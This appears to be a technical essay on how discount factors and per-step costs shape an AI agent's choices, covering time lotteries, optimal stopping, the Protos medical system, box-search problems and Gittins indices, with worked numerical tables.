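In the version with delays of up to 12 weeks, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) report in *Monotone Additive Statistics* that only 2.9% of participants chose the riskier date all five times, while 12.4% always chose the safer date. If participants had tossed a coin for each answer, about 3.1% would have fallen into each group, so the first figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The second is four times the coin-toss rate, which suggests that some people consistently avoid uncertain dates. Most people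 made some choices of each kind.

Part of the variation seems to depend on how likely the long delay is. Berman and Kirstein also tabulate an earlier experiment by Onay and Öncüler, in which 55 economics undergraduates chose between a certain and an uncertain date for the same payment. When the average delay was 2 months, 75% chose the certain date, compared with 62% at 6 months and 22% at 9 months. Participants received the same fee whatever they chose, so they had little reason to think hard. But the pattern is plausible. In an example from Mu and colleagues, a person may prefer waiting 1 day to a 1% risk of waiting 100 days, and yet prefer a 1% chance of no wait, with 100 days otherwise, to a certain wait of 99 days. Neither a convex nor a concave curve can produce both choices.

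In one experiment from *Chasing Tails* (Kagan, Hyndman and Davis, 2026), 316 participants chose between receiving $1 after 1 minute and receiving a different sum after a longer or uncertain wait, then sat through the wait for one of their choices. They required about $0.10 for each extra minute of average waiting time and about $0.05 for each extra minute of standard deviation, a measure of spread. Under a pure step cost, they would have required nothing for spread. When waits followed an exponential distribution, however, more spread did not make them less attractive.

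In further experiments, Kagan and colleagues held the average and spread of the waits constant and varied the shape of the distribution. Participants preferred risk spread thinly over many long waits to the same risk concentrated near the longest possible wait. Conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes, such as the slowest tenth of waits, predicted their choices well. These waits used up the participants' own time, unlike a delay of several weeks before a payment, so the two kinds of experiment may measure different things.

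People also differ from other animals in their preferences about variable delays. Berman and Kirstein cite surveys of feeding experiments that found a consistent preference for such delays across many species.

### Alternatives to exponential discounting

DeJarnette and colleagues propose two ways to accommodate a dislike of uncertain dates. One is to apply a function φ to the discounted prize, so that the agent maximises E[φ(γ^T · u)], where u is the prize's value. With φ(z) = −1/z and γ = 0.9, plan A scores −2.87 and plan B −4.26, so the agent prefers A, whose date is certain. The agent still behaves like an exponential discounter when choosing between certain dates.

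The drawback is that such an agent violates what DeJarnette and colleagues call stochastic impatience, a preference for pairing the larger prize with the earlier date. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two dated prizes the agent gets. In the first gamble, heads gives 4 at step 1 and tails gives 1 at step 10. In the second, heads gives 4 at step 10 and tails gives 1 at step 1. Under ordinary exponential discounting, the gambles are worth 1.97 and 1.15. With φ(z) = −1/z, they score −1.57 and −0.91, so the agent chooses the second gamble, where the larger prize comes later.

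This happens because the logarithm of γ^T · u is T log γ + log u, so on a log scale the effects of a shorter delay and a larger prize add. If φ makes the agent dislike spread in this total, the agent avoids gambles on the date, but it also avoids gambles that pair a large prize with an early date in one case and a small prize with a late date in the other. If φ is the logarithm, the agent is neutral about both. DeJarnette and colleagues prove that the conflict extends to a very broad class of models.

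Their other proposal keeps stochastic impatience but relaxes the von Neumann–Morgenstern mixing condition for gambles that span different dates. An experiment in *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk* (Lanier, Miao and colleagues, 2020) found some evidence that people are stochastically impatient.

Pan drops a different assumption, that people do not become more impatient as dates get further away. He shows that combining it with stochastic impatience implies a preference for small gambles on timing, even under a much weaker mixing condition. Without the assumption, an agent can maximise expected utility, dislike every uncertain date and still want the larger prize earlier. Pan notes that some experiments find that impatience rises with delay, while others find that it falls.

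Mu and colleagues keep the requirement that adding the same independent delay to two options should not reverse the choice between them. They show that exponential discounting is one of many rules that satisfy it. Another divides the worth of the prize by the expected value of γ^(−T), which gives 0.349 for plan A and 0.235 for plan B. Mixtures of such rules can produce the pair of choices in the 100-day example. Under one mixture, a 1% risk of waiting 100 days is equivalent to a certain wait of about 48 days, and a 99% risk is equivalent to about 52 days. An agent using this mixture therefore avoids the first gamble and accepts the second. However, such mixtures do not maximise expected utility.

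Berman and Kirstein instead consider how fast an agent accumulates prizes if it repeats a plan many times. Plans A and B both yield one success per 10 steps in the long run, so an agent that maximises this rate is indifferent between them. If the agent can start a new task as soon as it fails, plan C yields 0.8 successes per 4 steps, twice the rate of the others. This rate is a natural measure for an agent with a long queue of similar tasks. It does not fully account for the experiments, because indifference does not explain why 73% of participants chose the safer date in one question and 37% in another.

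*Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (Wang, 2026) assumes that larger rewards attract more attention, and from this derives a discount curve that is concave for short delays and convex for long ones. It predicts that people avoid uncertainty about when a reward will arrive only if the reward is large enough.

Most of these proposals assume that the prize will eventually arrive, so they do not directly cover plan C. If failure counts as an infinite delay, the expected value of γ^(−T) is infinite, and the rule from Mu and colleagues gives C a value of 0, as it would any plan that could fail. A designer could instead count failure as a finish at some late step. If that step were 40, C would be worth 0.068, but this value depends heavily on the step chosen.

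### Losses and the choice of zero

A discount factor removes the procrastination trap for many prizes, but it favours endless delay for unrewarded tasks. Suppose an agent has to carry out a repair that lowers its utility by 1 and brings it no benefit. If the designer multiplies utility by γ^T, with γ = 0.9, the repair is worth −0.9 at step 1, −0.349 at step 10 and −0.00003 at step 100. The agent does better the longer it waits, and never doing the repair is best, with a value of 0.

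This can be reasonable if γ represents a real chance that the process will end before the repair is due, but it is a mistake if the designer added γ to make the agent act promptly. With a step cost that runs until the repair is done, the value is −1 − cT, so the agent should make an unavoidable repair immediately.

The discount can also turn a worthwhile job into a loss. Suppose starting a job reduces the agent's utility by 0.7 and yields a prize of 1 five steps later. Without discounting, the job's net value is 0.3. With γ = 0.9, the prize is worth only 0.59 at the start, so the net value is −0.11 and the agent does best never to start.

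Theories of time lotteries usually exclude losses by assumption. Pan requires prizes to have non-negative worth, Mu and colleagues allow only positive payoffs, and Berman and Kirstein consider only positive payments. An AI system's utility function may have no such restriction, and its designer may not have thought about where its zero point is.

The zero point of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function doesn't affect how it ranks plans when time plays no part, but it can once utility is multiplied by γ^T. In the table below, success is always worth 1 more than failure, but each row adds a different constant to both values before multiplying by 0.9^T. Giving up at once counts as failure at step 0, and an agent that never finishes gets 0.

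| Success / failure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Give up at once | Never finish | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 / −2 | −0.349 | −0.518 | −0.787 | −2 | 0 | Never finish |
| 0.5 / −0.5 | 0.174 | 0.259 | 0.197 | −0.5 | 0 | B |
| 1 / 0 | 0.349 | 0.518 | 0.525 | 0 | 0 | C |
| 3 / 2 | 1.046 | 1.553 | 1.837 | 2 | 0 | Give up at once |

Multiplying an outcome's value by a discount factor pulls it towards zero as time passes. If all outcomes are negative, delay improves them. If even failure has a high positive value, the agent can do best by failing immediately, before that value decays. With a step cost of 0.02, adding a constant to every outcome's value adds the same amount to the value of every plan that ends, and A and B tie for first place in every row.

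In a simple task, a designer who multiplies by a discount factor can avoid both faults by assigning a positive value to success and a value of 0 to failure, giving up and never finishing. This does not work if some results are worse than doing nothing, because the discount makes a harmful result less bad the later it comes.

Another option is to leave the value of the result unchanged and subtract a separate penalty for time. Pan mentions a form from Fishburn and Rubinstein (1982) that adds a term depending only on time to the discounted prize. If the designer leaves the prize undiscounted, a time term of −cT gives the step cost. A time term of −w(1 − γ^T) gives a penalty that rises quickly at first and never exceeds w. With w = 1 and γ = 0.9, plans A and B keep their exponential values of 0.349 and 0.518, but C falls to 0.456 because the agent now loses utility for the time it spends failing.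 Adding the same constant to the utilities of success, failure and never finishing no longer changes the ranking, and a later loss is worse than an earlier one. But because the penalty is limited, the agent can again prefer to delay forever. Doing the repair at once lowers utility by 1 and never doing it lowers utility by w, so the agent has a reason to do it only if w is greater than 1.

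## When a penalised agent stops gathering information

Under a discount factor or a step cost, an agent loses utility by waiting for another observation. To maximise expected utility, it should keep observing while the expected gain from one more observation exceeds this loss, and then act. The loss is easy to calculate, but the gain is harder because an observation that does not improve the decision by itself may lead to others that do.

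### The stopping condition

In the yes/no question, each check points to the true answer 70% of the time, and the agent's belief depends only on its lead k. Let V(k) be the expected utility of following the best policy from a lead of k, counted from the current step. With a discount factor γ, the agent can answer now, which is worth p(k), or make another check:

V(k) = max{ p(k), γ · A(k) }

A(k) = u(k) · V(k + 1) + (1 − u(k)) · V(k − 1)

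Here u(k) = 0.3 + 0.4 · p(k) is the probability that the next check lengthens the lead. From a lead of 0, the next check always produces a lead of 1, so A(0) = V(1). An equation of this kind, which defines the value of each situation by the values of those that can follow it, is a Bellman equation. The agent should check again if γ · A(k) is larger than p(k), which is the same as

A(k) − p(k) > (1 − γ) · A(k)

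The left side is the expected gain from the check, and the right side is the loss from delay. With a fixed penalty of c per step, the loss is c, so the condition becomes A(k) − p(k) > c, with A(k) recalculated for that penalty.

Solving the equation for γ = 0.99 gives these values:

| Lead | Answer now | Check again | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.882 | Check |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.891 | Check |
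| 2 | 0.845 | 0.913 | Check |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.940 | Check |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.962 | Answer |

At a lead of 3, another check gains 0.022 and loses 0.009 to delay, so the agent checks again. At a lead of 4, another check gains 0.004 and loses 0.010, so the agent answers.

Neither condition depends on the number of checks already made, because past delay has multiplied the value of both options by the same factor or subtracted the same amount from both. An agent with a lead of 2 should do the same thing whether it reached that lead in two checks or twenty.

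### The yes/no question under different penalties

Since only the lead matters, the best policy is to answer as soon as the lead reaches some number K. To find K, we can calculate the policy's value for each candidate number and pick the one that gives the highest value.

For a step cost, this requires the average number of checks. Each check moves the count towards the true answer by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. When the agent stops, the count is K in favour of the true answer with probability p(K) and K against it otherwise, so the average final count is K · (2p(K) − 1). Dividing this by 0.4 gives the average number of checks, which is 3.4 for a lead of 2 and 9.3 for a lead of 4.

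For a discount factor γ, we need the average of γ^N, where N is the number of checks. When K = 2, the first two checks agree with probability 0.58, and the agent then answers. Otherwise they cancel and it starts again. The policy's value W therefore satisfies W = γ² · (0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 · W), which gives W = 0.49γ² / (1 − 0.42γ²). At γ = 0.95 this is 0.712. The same method works for larger leads but involves more algebra.

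| Penalty | Guess at once | Lead 1 | Lead 2 | Lead 3 | Lead 4 | Lead 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.816 | 0.870 | **0.882** | 0.875 |
| γ = 0.95 | 0.500 | 0.665 | **0.712** | 0.682 | 0.623 | 0.561 |
| γ = 0.90 | 0.500 | **0.630** | 0.602 | 0.511 | 0.417 | 0.337 |
| c = 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.690 | 0.810 | 0.863 | **0.874** | 0.864 |
| c = 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.650 | **0.672** | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.379 |
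| c = 0.10 | 0.500 | **0.600** | 0.500 | 0.286 | 0.033 | −0.229 |
| Average checks | 0 | 1 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 12.1 |

With γ = 0.99, the agent keeps checking until one answer leads by 4, and is then 96.7% likely to be right. With γ = 0.95, it stops at a lead of 2 and is 84.5% likely to be right. With γ = 0.90, it checks once and follows the result. One check is worth 0.7γ and an immediate guess is worth 0.5, so the agent should guess without checking when γ is below 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714. If each step instead subtracts a fixed amount from utility, the agent should guess without checking when that amount is above 0.2.

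The step costs of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 lead to the same three policies as the discount factors of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, but this is partly luck. The agent switches from answering after one check to waiting for a lead of 2 when γ rises above 0.920, or when c falls below 0.059. With γ = 0.93 it therefore waits for a lead of 2, while with c = 0.07 it answers after one check, even though both penalties remove 7% of a full prize for the first step. The step cost is harsher because it subtracts the same amount at every step, while the discount removes a share of a shrinking prize, and because it also penalises time spent reaching a wrong answer.

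The two penalties differ more when the stakes change. Suppose a right answer is worth 2 instead of 1. Under a discount factor, the value of every policy doubles, so the agent gathers as much information as before. Under a step cost, doubling the value of a right answer has the same effect on behaviour as halving c, so an agent with c = 0.1 would now wait for a lead of 2. A designer can therefore use a step cost, but not a discount factor, to make an agent check important questions more carefully than trivial ones.

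The zero point of utility matters too, as it did for the three plans. If a right answer is worth 0.5 and a wrong one −0.5, the gap between them is still 1, but an immediate guess is now worth 0. An agent with γ = 0.9 would wait for a lead of 2, which is worth 0.246, instead of stopping after one check, which is worth 0.18. However small γ was, the agent would never guess at once, because a discount can't reduce the value of a check below 0. The shift doesn't change when an agent with a step cost should stop.

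### Why looking one step ahead can stop too early

A simpler stopping rule compares answering now with answering after exactly one more check. This avoids solving the Bellman equation, but it fails badly on the yes/no question.

Suppose the agent has a lead of 1 and is 70% sure of its answer. One more check will raise the lead to 2 with probability 0.58, making the agent 84.5% sure. Otherwise, with probability 0.42, the lead will fall to 0 and the agent will be 50% sure. Its average chance of being right is 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as before, so the check doesn't seem to justify any delay. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore never makes a second check, even with γ = 0.99, and gets an expected utility of 0.693 instead of the 0.882 it could have had.

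At a lead of 1, another check can be worthwhile even though a single result can't make the agent prefer the other answer. If the lead falls to 0, the agent can check again, which raises its chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.7. If we include that option, checking at a lead of 1 is worth γ · (0.49 + 0.294γ). With γ = 0.99 that is 0.773, more than the 0.7 from answering now.

The problem gets worse as the lead grows, because reversing a lead of k takes at least k + 1 more checks. An agent that looks ahead k checks or fewer sees only the utility lost to delay. With γ = 0.99 and a lead of 3, an agent has to consider at least four more checks to see that continuing is worthwhile. Good's theorem, that free information never lowers expected utility, doesn't help here, because it allows the gain from an observation to be zero.

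### Protos and the cost of computation

An agent can also spend time computing what its existing observations imply. The stopping condition for checks also applies to each further stretch of computation. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) describes Protos, an experimental system that used this condition to decide how long to compute before recommending emergency treatment.

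Protos calculated upper and lower bounds on the probability of a disease and gradually tightened them. It compared the probability with a threshold, p*, above which treating the patient had a higher expected utility than not treating. At the start of each cycle, Protos estimated the expected value of computation, which was the expected utility of acting after one more stretch of computation minus that of acting immediately. For this estimate, it treated every probability between the bounds as equally likely. If this value was zero or negative, Protos stopped and recommended the action that was best at the midpoint of the bounds. It could also stop when both bounds were on the same side of p*, because more computation could not change the recommendation.

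To measure the harm of delay, Horvitz and Rutledge had Rutledge, an emergency physician, compare treatment at a given time with a gamble that would either cure the patient instantly or cause immediate, painless death. The worse the delay, the higher the probability of death at which he was indifferent between the two. They expressed the harm of each second in micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death.

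In one case, a patient had either a life-threatening respiratory problem that called for dangerous ventilation therapy or a minor reaction that would probably resolve with little treatment. The value of treating the severe problem fell quickly with delay. After 20 seconds, the expected value of computation was no longer positive, and Protos recommended against ventilation while p* still lay between its bounds on the probability. Horvitz and Rutledge then completed the calculation and found that the exact probability supported the same choice, though they note that this does not always happen.

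In a second run of the same case, the value of treatment declined more slowly, and computation remained worthwhile until the upper bound fell below p*, which took 40 seconds. Protos made the same recommendation in both runs, but it stopped in the urgent case because more certainty was not worth the delay, and in the less urgent case because it had proved which action was better.

A cardiac case shows a larger difference. The patient had either congestive heart failure, which calls for removing fluid, or a dangerously low blood volume, which calls for adding it, and the wrong treatment could kill. With the standard estimate of urgency, Protos computed for 115 seconds and proved that it should treat for heart failure. Horvitz and Rutledge then lowered the patient's blood pressure in the model, which raised the rate at which that treatment lost value from 0.001 to 0.008. Protos made the same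 recommendation after 30 seconds, without a proof. If these rates are per second, waiting 115 seconds would have left 89% of the treatment's value at the slower rate and 40% at the faster one, compared with 79% for stopping at 30 seconds at the faster rate.

Protos looked only one stretch of computation ahead, and Horvitz and Rutledge traced several faults to this. The estimated value of computation sometimes became positive again after reaching zero, so the system could have stopped too early. At other times the estimate stayed positive for several cycles while the expected utility of the eventual action kept falling. In response, they added versions that looked two or more stretches ahead.

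They also found that a faster decline sometimes made Protos compute for longer. The threshold p* depends on the value of treatment, so it moves as that value decays. If it moves at about the same speed as the converging bounds, it can stay between them, leaving the decision open. So when a time penalty affects some actions more than others, making it stronger does not always lead to an earlier decision.

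### Wald's test and falling confidence

Answering at a lead of K is an example of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s to compare two hypotheses. After each observation, the test updates the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other, and it stops when this ratio goes above an upper limit or below a lower one. In the yes/no question, both answers start out equally likely, so this ratio equals the odds of yes, and a limit on it is also a limit on the lead.

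The test takes less time on average than fixing the number of observations in advance because it stops early when the evidence is clear. An agent that waits for a lead of 2 makes 3.4 checks on average and is right 84.5% of the time, while one that always makes five checks and follows the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, explain when these fixed limits are optimal. Their agent chooses between two options while watching a noisy signal of the difference in their utilities, and loses a constant amount of utility per unit of time. If the agent knows the size of the difference but not which option is better, it should stop at a fixed level of confidence, however long that takes. If the evidence stays evenly balanced, noise has masked the difference so far and the agent is as uncertain as when it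 started, so it should keep watching.

If the agent does not know how much better one option is than the other, a long run of balanced evidence suggests that the two are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one would lose little utility. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, when the agent's initial uncertainty about each option follows a normal distribution, the estimated difference at which it should stop keeps falling and approaches zero.

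They also give an approximate formula. If the initial variance and the noise in each signal both equal 1, the agent should stop at time t when its estimate of the difference reaches 1/(2c(1 + t)²). With c = 0.05, we can turn this into the agent's confidence that it has chosen the better option:

| Time | Estimated difference needed to stop | Confidence at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 99.4% |
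| 4 | 0.4 | 74% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 59% |

An agent that follows this rule is more often right when it decides quickly, on average over the problems it expects to face. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that people show the same pattern in many choice experiments, where their slower decisions are less likely to match the choice they usually make. The pattern reverses if something outside the agent's control determines when it stops, because the agent then has more information when it stops later.

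A similar effect arises in the yes/no question if the agent is unsure how reliable its checks are. Suppose it begins with equal probabilities that every check is 70% reliable and that every check is a coin toss. After 20 checks that split evenly, the probability that the checks are reliable has fallen to 0.15, and another check would raise its chance of being right by only 0.03. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, it should stop and guess. An agent that was certain of the 70% figure would keep checking. So a constant penalty per step doesn't guarantee constant accuracy when the difficulty of the task is unknown, and a designer should expect the answers that took longest to be the least reliable.

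A deadline can also lower the required confidence. With five steps available and no other penalty, the agent can stop without loss once its lead is at least the number of checks remaining, since those checks could at most produce a tie. It needs a lead of 3 after three checks, but only 2 after four.

A penalty that weakens with time has the opposite effect. Under hyperbolic decay, for example, the prize's value is multiplied by 1/(1 + 0.2N) after N checks, always counted from the start of the task. An agent with a lead of 1 after its first check should answer, because a second check would reduce the prize's remaining value by 14%. If it had the same lead after 11 checks, it should continue, because another check would reduce the remaining value by only 6%.

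Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, for an agent that can stop only at a finite set of times, any finite sequence of limits is optimal under some schedule of costs. An observer therefore needs to know the agent's delay costs and initial beliefs, as well as its stopping times, to tell whether it is stopping sensibly.

### Opening boxes

The agent in the yes/no question has only one kind of check, so it never has to choose what to look at. In 1979, the economist Martin Weitzman studied a search problem that adds this choice. An agent faces several closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown size. Opening a box requires a fee and takes time. The agent can open boxes in any order, stop whenever it likes, and keep the best prize it has found. The prizes are independent, so opening one box gives no information about the others.

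The solution gives each box an index z, the size of a prize in hand that would make the agent indifferent between stopping and opening that box:

z = γ · E[max(x, z)] − c

Here x is the unknown prize, c is the fee and γ is the discount for the time it takes to open the box. The agent should open the box with the highest index first and stop when the best prize it has found exceeds the index of every unopened box.

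The best box to open first may have a lower average prize. Suppose γ = 1. Box A contains 10 or nothing with equal chances and costs 1 to open, while box B always contains 7 and costs 0.5. After fees, A is worth 4 on average and B is worth 6.5, but A's index is 8 and B's is 6.5. Opening A first, and B only if A is empty, is worth 7.25 on average. Opening B first and then A is worth 7. The agent benefits from A's high prize and can still open B if A is empty.

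In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) test language models on a variant of this problem. Exactly one box contains a prize, worth 1, and the agent knows how likely each box is to hold it. At each step the agent can verify a box, which reveals whether the prize is there and multiplies the eventual reward by γ, or commit to a box and end the task. Unlike Weitzman's agent, it can commit to a box without verifying it. The boxes are also not independent, because finding one empty makes the remaining boxes more likely to hold the prize. Weitzman's index therefore does not apply directly.

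Suppose there are two boxes, and let q be the probability that the prize is in the more likely one. Committing to that box is worth q. Verifying either box reveals where the prize is, so the agent is certain to get it one step later, which is worth γ. The agent should therefore commit if q is greater than γ and verify if q is less than γ.

In their description of the task, Ding and colleagues state this rule for any number of boxes, but it fails with three. Suppose the boxes are equally likely to hold the prize and γ = 0.4. Committing immediately is worth 1/3, or 0.333, which is below 0.4, so by the rule the agent should verify a box first. With probability 1/3, it finds the prize. Otherwise two boxes remain, and its best option is to commit to one, with a half chance of being right. Verifying first is therefore worth 0.4 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 0.267, less than 0.333.

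The algorithm in the same paper and the proof in its appendix use a different condition, which handles this case correctly. If V′ is the best value available after a failed check, verifying the most likely box is worth

γ · (q + (1 − q) · V′)

The agent should commit if q is at least this large. With two boxes, a failed check reveals the location of the prize, so V′ = 1 and the agent should commit if q is at least γ. With more boxes, V′ is usually below 1, because a failed check leaves some doubt. Verifying is then worth less than γ, so the agent should still commit whenever q is above γ, and may do better to commit even when q is below it.

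The error grows with the number of boxes. Under the correct condition, an agent facing three or more equally likely boxes should commit at once whenever γ is below one half. With ten boxes and γ = 0.4, committing at once gives an expected reward of 0.1. An agent that followed the simpler rule would keep verifying until only two boxes remained, and its expected reward would be 0.067.

We can confirm the algorithm's answer in another way. A successful check ends the search, so a policy is just an order in which to verify boxes and a number m of failed checks after which to commit to the next box. If the boxes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, in the order the agent considers them, this policy is worth

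γp₁ + γ²p₂ + … + γ^m · p_m + γ^m · p_(m+1)

The agent should check the most likely boxes first, because earlier terms have larger multipliers. It then only has to choose m. For three equal boxes with γ = 0.4, the values for m = 0, 1 and 2 are 0.333, 0.267 and 0.24.

This formula gives another example of the danger of looking only one step ahead. With probabilities of 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28, and γ = 0.6, committing at once is worth 0.44 and verifying one box first is worth 0.432, so a single check seems to lower expected utility. But being prepared to verify two boxes is worth 0.466, the best value available.

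### How the penalty affects the choice of signal

Some agents can choose between accumulating evidence gradually and looking for a single decisive fact that they will probably not find on any given attempt. These approaches can take the same average time but differ in how much that time varies, so an agent's choice depends on its attitude to an uncertain finishing time.

Zhong (2017), in *Time preference and information acquisition*, works out an example. An agent wants to know which of two equally likely states is true. It starts with one unit of uncertainty, measured by a quadratic function of its belief, and can remove uncertainty at an average rate of at most one unit per unit of time. It acts once it is certain, and receives a prize of 1, which is discounted by e^(−t), where t is the time taken. Zhong compares three ways to learn:

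| Method | Time until certain | Value with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Pure accumulation | Exactly 1 | 0.368 |
| Gradual noisy signal | Varies, average 1 | 0.459 |
| Rare decisive signal | Varies most, average 1 | 0.500 |

Under pure accumulation, the remaining uncertainty falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. The favoured state may change, but the agent's confidence at any given time is the same whichever state it favours. Halfway through, it is 85% sure of that state. With a gradual noisy signal, the agent's belief moves up and down at random until it reaches certainty. With a rare decisive signal, the agent learns nothing until the signal arrives and reveals the true state. The signal arrives at a constant rate of once per unit of time.

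All three methods take the same average time because each removes the same total uncertainty with the agent working at full capacity. Because the discount function e^(−t) is convex, the agent prefers the method with the most variable finishing time. Zhong proves that no full-capacity method has a more variable finishing time than waiting for a decisive signal, so that method is optimal for every convex discount function, including exponential and hyperbolic ones. If each unit of delay instead reduces utility by the same amount, only the average time matters, and the three methods have the same value.

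The same reasoning favours pure accumulation under a penalty that accelerates with time. A later version of this work, *Information Acquisition and Time-Risk Preference* (Chen and Zhong, 2025), also identifies the strategies with the most and the least variable finishing times, but for an agent that stops at fixed levels of confidence and need not reach certainty. *Martingale Embedding* (2025) extends the analysis to general discount functions, which may be convex at some times and concave at others. The best policy then alternates between accumulating information that the agent cannot yet act on and waiting for a signal strong enough to act on immediately.

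In some problems, the agent can also choose how accurate its decisive signal should be. For this case, Zhong (2019), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Acquisition*, finds that the agent should look for a signal that would confirm what it already believes and justify immediate action. If none arrives, it should look for increasingly precise but less frequent signals. Without confirmation, the agent becomes less confident and expects less value from the decision. Under a discount factor, it then loses less by waiting, so it can wait longer for better evidence.

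This matters more when the agent loses more of the prize during a typical decision. In Zhong's example, a delay of average length removes 63% of the prize, and the choice of method changes the result by more than a third. The effect is much smaller in the yes/no question. If we replace the ordinary checks with ones that return an 84.5% reliable answer with probability 0.29 and otherwise return nothing, the agent takes 3.4 steps on average, the same as waiting for a lead of 2. With γ = 0.95, these checks are worth 0.715, compared with 0.712 for the ordinary ones.

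The decisive strategy also often leaves the agent without a useful answer if someone stops it early. Halfway to the average finishing time, it still has no information in 61% of cases, while an agent using pure accumulation would be 85% sure. Partial knowledge has no value in Zhong's model. A designer who expects to interrupt the agent and use its provisional answer should therefore include the value of that answer in the utility function. Otherwise, the discount may favour a method that often has no useful answer when interrupted.

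Zhong's result also requires that the agent is free to design its own signals and that each unit of information gathered today saves exactly one unit later. If some ways of combining evidence are more efficient than others, average finishing times will differ, and the fastest method may be the best choice under any penalty.

Many agents can choose only from a fixed set of sources. Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2021) study this case in *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information*. In their example, a governor divides a limited number of disease tests among several cities to estimate the total number of cases. Each source gives normally distributed signals about one part of an unknown total. Under certain conditions on the agent's initial beliefs, the best plan is to begin with the most informative source, add others at fixed times and end with a constant mixture. Because this plan minimises the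 agent's uncertainty at every moment, Liang and colleagues show that it is optimal whenever the agent stops, under both geometric discounting and a separate waiting cost. In such cases, the time penalty affects how long the agent gathers information but not how it divides its attention among sources during that time.

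## How discounting ends exploration in an unknown environment

Unlike the agent in the yes/no question, which answers once and is done, many agents act and learn indefinitely, and each action both earns a reward and reveals something about the environment. *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014) gives the example of a clinical trial in which each new patient receives one of several treatments with unknown success rates. Choosing the treatment that looks best so far is called exploitation, and choosing another to learn more about it is called exploration. A patient given an exploratory treatment may miss a cure, but the result can improve the treatment of every later patient.

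A discount factor shrinks the later benefit of exploring but not the immediate loss of reward. The agent may therefore rationally stop exploring for good while it is still wrong about which action is best. A fixed penalty per step doesn't have this effect on an agent that will act at every step anyway, because it lowers the reward from every action by the same amount.

### A known arm and an unknown arm

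The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent pulls one of several arms at each step and receives a reward. Suppose there are two arms. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 with an unknown probability θ and otherwise gives 0, and the agent initially considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the agent's expected reward from the next pull of the unknown arm is m = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is 1/2 before any pulls, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure.

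Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, gives a recursion for this choice. If the known arm pays λ, the most the agent can expect to gain over always pulling the known arm is

V(s, f) = max{ 0, m − λ + γ · [m · V(s + 1, f) + (1 − m) · V(s, f + 1)] }

The term m − λ is the immediate gain or loss from pulling the unknown arm, and the term in square brackets is the expected gain from later steps, given what the pull reveals. Pulling the known arm reveals nothing, so, as Edwards points out, once it is the best choice, it remains the best choice indefinitely.

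The Gittins index of the unknown arm is the value of λ at which the agent is indifferent between the two arms. It is also the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that the agent can get by pulling the arm and stopping when it likes. In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins showed that, with any number of arms, it is optimal to work out each arm's index separately and always pull the arm with the highest one. This saves a great deal of calculation, because ten arms with 100 possible states each have 100^10 joint states but only 1,000 indices. The proof requires that arms do not change while the agent leaves them alone. It also requires a constant discount factor and an unlimited future, and *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) notes that without these the rule is not optimal in general.

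The table gives the index of the unknown arm for three discount factors. The values for γ = 0.75 come from Gittins's 1979 paper, as reproduced in *Gittens [sic] Index* (2019), a short online explanation. The other two columns follow from Edwards's recursion.

| Results so far | Expected payoff | Index, γ = 0.75 | Index, γ = 0.9 | Index, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
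| One success | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| One failure | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| One of each | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Two failures | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

The index is always higher than the expected payoff, because the arm might turn out to be good and the agent can leave it if it doesn't. The difference grows with γ, because a more patient agent gives more weight to the later payoffs from a good arm.

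An agent with γ = 0.75 first tries the unknown arm because its index of 0.62 exceeds the known payoff of 0.5. If that pull fails, the index drops to 0.43 and the agent never pulls the arm again. Another pull would lose 0.17 in expected immediate reward, which is more than the discounted value of what the agent might learn.

Suppose that θ is 0.6, so the unknown arm is the better one. Continuing the recursion shows that this agent abandons the arm as soon as failures outnumber successes. This happens on the first pull 40% of the time, and it can still happen after early successes. The lead of successes over failures is a random walk, and the probability that it ever falls below zero is (1 − θ)/θ, or 0.4/0.6. The agent therefore permanently abandons the better arm two-thirds of the time. With θ = 0.8 it does so a quarter of the time, and the average over all values of θ above 0.5 is 39%.

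The agent has made no error by its own utility function. Losing 0.1 at every future step adds up to only 0.4 when γ = 0.75. Over a million steps, the same loss amounts to 100,000 successes, which would matter to a designer who chose γ only to keep the sums finite.

A more patient agent makes this mistake less often. With γ = 0.99, it keeps trying the unknown arm if the first two tries fail, but gives up after a third failure, when the index is about 0.47. An arm with θ = 0.6 has a 6.4% chance of failing three times in a row. Chakravorty and Mahajan cite several proofs that an agent following the index eventually settles on one arm forever, and that there is a positive probability that this arm is not the best one. Hutter notes that this can happen for any γ below 1.

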